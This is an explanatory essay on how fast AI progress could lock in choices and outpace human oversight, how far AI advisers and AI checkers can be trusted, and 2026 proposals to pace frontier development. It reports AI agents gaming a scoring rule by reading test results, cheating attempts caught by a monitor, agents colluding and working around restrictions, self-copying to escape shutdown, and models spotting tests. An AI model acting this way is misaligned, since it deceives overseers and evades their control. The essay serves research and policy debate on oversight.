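People have lost power many times and won it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Even then, they could be numerous and prosperous. Lock-in is the process by which early choices become permanent, perhaps before most people have had a say.

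Some choices are hard to reverse because of their consequences. Sandberg gives the examples of using up an irreplaceable resource and releasing information that nobody can take back. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to bring many such decisions in quick succession, including what rights digital minds should have and who owns resources in space. The first country to claim an asteroid or to give AI systems property rights would create owners with an interest in keeping the rule that made them owners.

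Other choices could last because AI enforces them. Dictatorships have weakened when dictators died, officials changed their minds, or soldiers went home. An AI system could keep following the same instructions for as long as its hardware was maintained, and could train its successors to do the same.

People can also lose the ability to object. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes the theoretical argument that every decision that bypasses people weakens their ability to judge the next one. Eventually they would lack the expertise and standing to challenge AI decisions, even though they still voted and held office. A country could slow this process by requiring officials to practise making decisions that AI usually makes.

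Many people would have no say in the first decisions because events would move too fast. If events ran ten times as fast, 40 years' worth of decisions would fall between two American presidential elections. Delaying every decision isn't always safer, because existing dangers continue in the meantime. Sandberg's example is nuclear war, which remains a risk each year until someone removes its cause. People also sometimes want a decision to be hard to reverse, as when a constitution makes basic rights hard to repeal.

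### Property, law, votes, switches and rivals

Owning property would protect people only if their property grew as fast as the economy. If someone's savings grow by 5% in a year in which the economy grows tenfold, their share of the world's wealth falls to about a tenth of what it was. After a second such year, it falls to about a hundredth. They could still be richer than before in most ways, but land and energy might cost far more. An AI adviser could move their savings into the right companies within minutes, but only if ordinary investors could buy shares in those companies. In the debate over Davidson's post, one commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI. People with no savings would depend on redistribution from the start, and Caplan's worry about a vast workforce resenting idle owners would apply to everyone who had savings.

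The law can be slow and still work, because the threat of punishment influences people in advance. A company that expects to lose a lawsuit in three years may behave well now. The threat is weaker if breaking the law could give someone control of the courts before a judge hears the case. AI could also flood courts with filings that judges had to read at human speed, or help draft laws so complicated that citizens couldn't use them without AI.

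Votes are one of the few kinds of influence that don't depend on being useful or rich, but members of the US House of Representatives face election only every two years. If the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, it would grow about 100-fold between elections. Voters would be judging a government on its handling of systems that no longer existed. They could still elect people who promised general limits on AI, and they could protest or strike without waiting for an election. Protests and strikes would be much more effective while companies and armies still needed people.

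Control of electricity and chips seems a firmer protection, because AI can't run without them however fast it thinks. Data centres are large and easy to find, and chip factories take years to build. But somebody has to decide to cut the power. If a hospital, a bank and an army all depended on the same systems, switching them off would do immediate harm, and each would want the others to go first. In a coup, the plotters might control the switch. A misaligned system could also have copied itself elsewhere already. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, and a connection of ten gigabits a second can copy that in about 13 minutes. The copy would still need many chips to run on, so guarding and counting the world's large collections of chips would be more useful than watching one power switch.

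Rivalry between AI systems is the only one of these protections that could work as fast as the danger. One company's system could spot another's attack in seconds, and if the leading companies stayed within weeks of each other, each would find it harder to dominate. But rivals can cooperate against a third party, as the 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated when they were supposed to work separately. Rivalry also gives every company a reason to remove people who slow it down. People would benefit from this rivalry only if some of the systems reliably worked for them.

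## Could AI advisers or faster human minds help people keep up?

People might not need to think quickly if fast systems reliably worked for them. Heads of government can't read every file, so they rely on civil servants to read them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help a great deal, but still think human brains and institutions' schedules will limit how fast people can make good decisions. The time an adviser saves depends on how much of each decision people hand over.

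### Four ways to use a fast adviser

Suppose AI speeds up drug design, and a medicines regulator receives far more applications. An AI system could explain the trial evidence and leave an official to weigh it. It could recommend approval or refusal, which the official would accept or overrule. It could check decisions made by other AI systems and pass doubtful ones to the official. Or it could approve medicines itself within limits officials had set, such as approving only new doses of drugs already on sale.

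The table uses invented but plausible times, and assumes that the checking system flags one application in 50.

| Arrangement | What the official decides | Official's time | Applications handled in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI explains | Whether to approve each medicine | 4 hours each | 2 |
| AI recommends | Whether to overrule the AI | 10 minutes each | 48 |
| AI checks other AI | What to do about flagged cases | 30 minutes per flagged case | 800 |
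| AI acts within limits | What the limits are | Weeks beforehand, then none | As many as arrive |

The arrangements that save the most time also leave the official knowing least about each medicine. Ten minutes is enough to read a recommendation but not to find a mistake in the trial data behind it. The official could end up approving almost everything and still take the blame, like Sandberg's drone pilots. People can take their time thinking if they set limits beforehand, as the designers of trading pauses did. But the limits go out of date if the situation changes faster than officials can revise them. Also, in 2026 some AI agents worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

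### How good the advice is

Forecasting is a good test of advice because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting site, ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. The professionals' team won by 1.25 points a question, too little to rule out luck, compared with about 20 points a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of only 0.26 points in the next tournament, although the four highest-ranked individuals were all human.

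Other comparisons put AI close to the best human forecasters. AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that AI hadn't equalled them in its work for clients, though it admitted that the sample was small.

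AI forecasters have a clearer advantage in speed than in accuracy. A team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, whereas an AI system can answer almost at once. A minister could therefore ask for a forecast just before a meeting instead of commissioning one weeks ahead.

Most questions in these tournaments are about what will happen, but a minister usually wants to know what will happen if the government takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), a blog post based on conversations with the institute's staff, reports that AI systems did much worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier. The staff thought AI was still behind superforecasters on them. The post also says that forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize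 problem that year, and OpenAI's system solved one in September. Any single 5% event can happen by chance, but repeated errors in the same direction are worrying. During an intelligence explosion, people would most need to forecast the pace of AI.

### When people follow bad advice

An adviser with a good average record can still do harm if people can't tell when it is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI model they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%.

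In a later experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When people earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI a little less and got 17% right. In another experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking, and people almost stopped declining to answer. The questions were designed to make the AI fail, so these experiments are evidence of how people respond to a bad adviser, but they don't measure how often AI advisers are bad.

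People can learn which advisers to trust if they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, so they did not favor the accurate assistant.

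Even feedback gave students only limited protection. In the first experiment, they had seen the always-wrong assistant fail four times in a row, and it still persuaded 61% of them on a final question they were unsure about. They noticed that it was often wrong but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or trying to mislead them, which an official with a misaligned adviser would need to know.

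People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct advice from an AI in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they introduced errors about twice as often as they corrected them. When the advice was more detailed and included explanations, they followed it more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

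Human input is most useful when the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Showing people the AI's two best guesses raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. On the questions it got wrong, the gain was about 5 points and could have been due to chance.

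Skilled researchers would also find it hard to know when to follow advice. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude Mythos Preview what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the AI suggestion only about 20% of the time. Following the advice would usually have helped in the first group and hurt in the second, but a researcher in the middle of the work doesn't know which kind of moment it is.

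### Using AI to check AI

If people can't judge every answer, another AI system might do it for them. An automated reviewer at Anthropic reads every proposed change to the company's code before it goes in. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a real gain, because very good engineers had missed those bugs. But the reviewer would still have missed most of them, and the figure doesn't show how many false alarms people would have had to examine. People at Anthropic also still review code, and they have become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it.

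The April 2026 experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how much can depend on how the work is checked. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two people recovered 23%. Each copy could run code, share results on a forum and submit ideas to a server for scoring. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

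The agents tried to get around the scoring rule people had written. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another ran code against tests to read off the results it was supposed to predict. Anthropic's researchers caught this and disqualified the entries. The best legitimate method recovered 94% of the gap on new maths tasks and 47% on new coding tasks. On the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, it gave no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic concluded that checking results, rather than having ideas, could become the main bottleneck in safety research.

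In a follow-up study, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to monitor about 1,600 records of the agents' work for cheating, and the monitor found attempts in 39, or 2.4%. At an hour per record, a person could check the flagged ones in about a week but would need 40 weeks to read them all. The monitor may have missed some attempts. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but newer models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

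### Trusting an adviser nobody can fully check

A person thinking at ordinary speed who can't check a fast AI adviser could ask a second AI to check it. But then the person has to trust the second AI, and a third would raise the same problem. Adding checkers helps only if the chain ends in something the person can judge.

People could build up trust in AI advisers in steps, with each system supervising a slightly more capable one. In an Anthropic study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours fixing an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version the company released. This suggests that a weaker system can improve a stronger one, but the scores came from benchmarks that only roughly measure real behaviour. A flaw that the benchmarks missed could spread from each system to the next.

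Consulting several advisers helps if they make different mistakes. If three advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But suppose half of each adviser's errors come from a flaw that all three share, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. A majority is then wrong almost 6% of the time. The chance that all three are wrong together rises from 0.1% to about 5%, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if their errors were independent.

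The forecasting tournaments give some idea of the gain in practice. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026 the best single bot scored 4.5 points per question below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, Wilson found that all 274 bots together scored 12 points below the professionals.

Spot checks provide the feedback that the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed. They work for questions that a person can settle soon, if the adviser can't tell which answers someone will check. Building a good record still takes time. If 300 random checks find no errors, a person can be 95% confident that the adviser errs less than 1% of the time. At one check per working day, that takes more than a year. By then the company would probably have replaced the adviser with a newer model,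 and the old record would be weak evidence about the new one. Several people could share the checks, but nobody can check advice about the next 20 years soon enough to build a record.

Some claims come with proofs that a program can check, such as theorems written in Lean. Software can sometimes come with a proof that it meets its specification, and an AI adviser could prove that a budget adds up or that a timetable has no clashes. Nobody can prove in this way that the budget is wise, and someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want.

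### Which problems can wait for better AI?

In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the argument that there is little point in preparing for anything except making superintelligence safe. Some people who expect superintelligence argue that an AI with the wrong goals will take over, so other problems won't matter, and that one with the right goals will solve those problems better than people could. MacAskill and Moorhouse do agree that some work should wait. Searching for drugs by hand, for example, makes less sense if AI will soon do it far better.

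Part of their test is whether a problem would arrive before the AI that could solve it. If so, people can't leave the problem for that AI. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country. Others couldn't then use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. AI could also disrupt public debate before anyone had an AI able to help repair it.

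Other problems may arise late but have to be dealt with early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. New treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and people need years to learn enough to make good decisions. Leaders' terms also last years, so the people in office when an intelligence explosion starts may still be there when it ends. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and the problem is two years away, even an excellent AI adviser that arrives next year will be too late to help.

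Agreements to share power also have to come early, while nobody knows who will win. At that stage the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

Early work can also determine who gets good advice and when. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start training their staff now and to remove the rules that stop officials from using the best models. They also worry that AI advisers might flatter politicians or serve their narrow interests. Developers could prevent this by deciding in advance how the systems should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse would postpone some other problems. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems until AI has helped people think about how to share them.

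They would leave most work on nanotechnology, and on technologies that change what people want, until later. This order depends on guesses about which technology comes first, and forecasters have a poor record on AI. Acting early is also risky, because a rule written in 2027 by people who don't understand the problem could last 60 years. But relying on a later AI means betting that it arrives in time and that the people who control it will want to help.

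### Efficient but no longer legitimate

The legal philosopher John Danaher argues that even an adviser that was always right could leave people badly governed. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he worries about public decisions that depend so heavily on algorithms that people can no longer take part in them or understand them. He thinks a legitimate government needs more than good results, and that the people it governs should be able to follow how it reaches decisions, object to them and have some influence over them.

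Danaher builds on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Estlund's reply to someone who claims the right to govern because they know best was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Suppose an AI system decides planning applications in seconds and makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced. A family refused permission to build a house may accept that the system is usually right, but they still have reason to complain if nobody can explain the refusal in terms they could dispute.

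Danaher considers whether people could resist such systems or adapt to them, for instance by keeping human reviewers or enhancing people's abilities. He doubts that either would be enough. Resisting means giving up large benefits, and reviewers would struggle to understand decisions based on far more data than a person can take in. The experiments on overriding AI advice support his doubts about reviewers.

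Most people don't understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but many still accept its authority because elected politicians gave it a limited job and can change the law. An AI system that acted within limits could be legitimate in the same way, if citizens understood the limits and could really change them. It could also explain its decisions more patiently than an overworked official does. But the reason it gave might not be the real one, and people would need to know the real reason before they could challenge the decision.

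### Could people think faster?

People might become faster themselves instead of relying on fast advisers. Brain emulation is the most radical proposal, because an emulated brain could run at whatever speed its hardware allowed. Scientists would have to map a person's neurons and connections, work out how each one behaves and simulate them all on a computer.

Maps of brain wiring are still far from human scale. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about 1/500 of the mouse's whole brain. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Correcting the fly map took about 33 years of human work, so at the same effort per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million years of work. AI is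 good at tracing neurons in images and could cut this drastically.

Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring, though. Scientists have known the wiring of a small worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody has yet made a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. Researchers have used the fly map to predict which neurons respond when the fly tastes sugar, which is encouraging but much less than an emulation. If it takes superhuman AI to develop brain emulation, emulation will arrive too late to help people through the early part of an intelligence explosion.

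Enhancing living brains looks less promising as a route to speed. In 2023, brain implants let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary speech. Such implants restore lost abilities but have not made healthy people think faster. They would also be limited by how fast the brain itself can take in information.

Drugs don't seem to help people keep up either. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers stimulants and asked them to solve puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a limited space. The volunteers tried harder, but the quality of their effort fell. Choosing embryos by their genes would take even longer to help, because the children would need some 20 years to grow up. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points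 on average.

Any method that worked well would create a new divide between accelerated people and everyone else. Sandberg warns that speedups can worsen inequality between agents running at different speeds. The first buyers would probably be rich people, companies and governments. If one company emulated its staff a month before its rivals and ran the emulations at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 83 subjective years to plan before anyone else started. Later buyers could reach the same speed but would not make up the lost time. In the economy of emulated minds that Hanson describes, people who stay at human speed have retired.

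Emulating a person wouldn't speed up the original, who would go on living at ordinary speed beside a fast copy. The copy might be a good adviser at first, since it would start with the same memories and values. But if the two met once a week, a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live about 19 years between meetings. The original would soon be taking advice from someone with centuries of experience they didn't share, and would have no better way to check that advice than if it came from any other fast adviser.

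## Could the process be slowed to a pace people can manage?

If people can't speed up their own thinking and can't fully check the fast systems that advise them, they could instead try pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that checks and institutions can keep up. Another approach is to let the process run fast but decide beforehand how to respond, as stock exchanges did when they designed circuit breakers. Pacing would give people more time during an intelligence explosion, but it also requires planning beforehand, because a government can't impose a speed limit within weeks unless someone has already written the rules and worked out how to check compliance.

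### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify this. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change which company was in the lead. Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics.

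On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Like Anthropic, they asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown.

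By September, leaders of the two top companies wanted an actual slowdown. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He also wanted the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

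Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on standards and speed limits, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

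The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as the blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block dangerous ones, and evaluators would work inside each company. Regulators could also stop a company from passing a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

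The law would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model much stronger than earlier ones to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

Some politicians want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

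### What a 90-day wait would buy

Chan and colleagues estimate that a year's progress at today's pace could eventually take five weeks, or 35 days. At that speed, a 90-day wait would cover

90 ÷ 35 ≈ 2.6 years of progress

| Length of the wait | Progress at today's pace | Progress at twice today's pace | Progress if a year's worth takes five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 months |
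| 60 days | 2 months | 4 months | 1.7 years |
| 90 days | 3 months | 6 months | 2.6 years |

A delay would hold back less progress than this, because the company's staff and older models could continue their research. But the table shows how much more a delay matters once AI is progressing quickly.

People would still have only 90 days. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so evaluators could study a new model closely and finish with about two weeks to spare. Engineers could also make repairs. Anthropic's training delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Congress could pass an emergency law, as it did in 13 days in 2008. Ninety days would not be enough to negotiate a treaty, write technical standards or retrain people who had lost their jobs.

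The wait would also make each round of improvement take at least 90 days, so at most four rounds would fit into a year. By Ord's argument, that minimum rules out a true runaway. Anthropic compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Four rounds could still bring enormous change if each made AI much better. A company might also avoid the wait by improving a model in many steps, each too small for the new version to count as much stronger. To prevent this, regulators would need to compare each version with the last one that went through a wait, not the one just before it.

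The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait is far too short. He supposes that after six more generations of models, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. By the same reasoning, six 90-day waits would add about 18 months, within the year or two that Amodei wants. Gaining a year would take 26 generations with the shorter wait and about four with the longer one.

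Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop unconditionally instead of holding off until its competitors adopt the longer wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers even 60 to 90 days too short and told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic says it may lengthen its own wait over time.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On the same day as Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal, to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even an AI with exactly the right goals could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had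 sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor its models.

Altman and Brockman would measure how smart a model is using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a model that predicts text better has a lower score on both.

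Pachocki had proposed this measure eight days earlier. It reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. A limit on computing power would miss many of the gains from better algorithms, and Anthropic has revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Tenobrus of METR, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity much better than computing power alone for this reason. Models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, so a limit on perplexity would partly limit hidden reasoning.

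In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. The most basic is that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's models on pretraining loss and on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capabilities index, which measures overall ability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

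| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that a model's loss looked worse without making the finished model weaker. For instance, a company might leave some material out of the first stage of training and teach it later.

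He also objects that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's larger recent models also scored better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, but Kaplan warns that this comparison is hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

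He would also track the abilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but harder to measure. Every training run produces a loss figure, whereas a test of whether a model evades monitors may fail if the model detects that it is being tested.

Perplexity also has no obvious human score to compare with, so companies would need other tests to decide how far above people a given limit was. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from tests on its private code.

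### Deciding before it starts

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare for an intelligence explosion before it starts, because it would move faster than ordinary policymaking. They set three priorities: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and preparing society to adapt.

Existing rules poorly cover companies' internal use of AI. Standard reports and outside auditors could help fill this gap, and the auditors might be based inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors already are at nuclear plants. Governments could constrain an explosion by limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, or by arranging with data centres to pause particular research jobs. They could also require companies to test automated research systems on isolated networks. To steer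 progress, they could offer prizes, tax breaks or computing power for work on safety and neglected diseases.

Adapting would require emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. Chan and colleagues also want better medical defences against biological attacks, and AI tools that help citizens detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. Legal and physical safeguards like these can take years to build.

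A useful emergency plan must specify who acts, what they do, and when they start and stop, as Anthropic also says of pauses. For example, a legislature could decide in 2027 that if AI research at any company runs at five times its 2025 speed for a month, the company must stop using its newest model for research until an agency has tested it. The agency would need frequent measurements, because if a year's progress took five weeks, 2.6 years' worth would happen between quarterly reports and about ten months' worth between monthly ones.

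Exercises can reveal mistakes in a plan before anyone has to use it. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Players take the roles of ministers, company heads, foreign governments and sometimes the AI systems, and respond to events the organisers announce. A player acting as regulator might discover that the law lets her withdraw a product from sale but not stop a company from using an unreleased model. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in developing its scenario.

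A few hours of role-play can't show what an AI system would do, and the players rehearse only the dangers that the organisers imagined. But it is much better to discover a gap in preparations this way than in an emergency. Governments can also agree beforehand on ways to communicate. The United States and China have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

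### Checking that rivals have slowed down

A limit lasts only if each competitor believes the others are keeping to it. The temptation to cheat grows with the pace of progress. If software efficiency doubled every month, a company that secretly kept working through a 90-day pause would end it with software eight times as efficient as when the pause began.

Each limit would require different inspections. To enforce a cap on training, inspectors would need to know where the large collections of chips are and what they are computing. A waiting period is harder to police because a company could keep using the new model for other work, so inspectors would have to see which model its research programs were using and what they were using it for. A cap on perplexity would require every company to test its models on the same text, which would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

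Companies within one country could rely on evaluators with the same access as employees. Amodei compares this to bank supervisors working alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access has been narrower in practice, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that audits would restrain a company that followed the letter of the rules but not their purpose.

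Anthropic's slowdown shows why outside checks matter. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, nobody outside the company saw the original date for its next training run or will see the run begin. The 14-day rule exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. There is some reason to believe the delay is real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in documents for investors, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

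Checking another country is much harder. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it, and each stationed inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. But such regimes took decades to build, and AI is easier to hide than missiles, which inspectors can count. A model is a file that anyone can copy, and the same chips can train a model or serve customers.

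If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 10^11 chip-seconds, so about 13,000 chips could finish it in 90 days. The largest AI companies have many times that number. Satellites might spot a data centre by its size and power supply, but they couldn't show whether it was breaking an agreement. Anthropic similarly distinguishes detecting a violation from the more demanding task of verifying that everyone has stopped.

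### The case against slowing down

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself, because it calls for AI regulation. A company could do this by supporting tests that small competitors can't afford. The waiting period is a weak example of regulatory capture, because it applies to models that advance the frontier and would burden the leading companies most. Mandatory audits might do more to keep newcomers out, unless the law exempted companies far behind the leaders.

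Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better grounds for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of Amodei's plan, says the only federal bill the company has backed was an industry draft. That draft would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says that states should mostly be free to pass stronger rules and that obeying the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Bullock proposes writing the strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear a different kind of capture, in which dangerous development continues with official approval.

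A slowdown could also help rivals who don't join it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones. If they kept their present pace while American progress stopped for two 90-day waits, they would nearly close the gap. But they owe much of their speed to learning from American models and from methods that American companies have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that without this they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

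ChinaTalk expects restrictions on American research to cost part of the lead but probably not all of it. Longer delays before release might preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. Amodei's waiting period restricts how companies use models internally, so it wouldn't automatically have this effect. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would help protect the American lead but might make Chinese leaders less willing to agree to a slowdown.

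Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if a slowdown delayed the end of malaria by 90 days, about 150,000 more people would die. If the slowdown also reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 55,000, it would save as many lives on average. Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk, and a delay that achieved nothing would only add deaths. A waiting period would do less harm than a general pause, because medical researchers could use the new model while the company waited to use it for AI research.

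Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence. Kahn calls this circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is still serious, because a person can't respond to an attack by AI agents as fast as a defensive system can. But maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws on Anthropic's public list, so many would have gained more from extra time than from a model that found more flaws. Governments could let defenders use new models during a wait, as Anthropic does for security work, but they would need to prevent companies from labelling ordinary research as defence.

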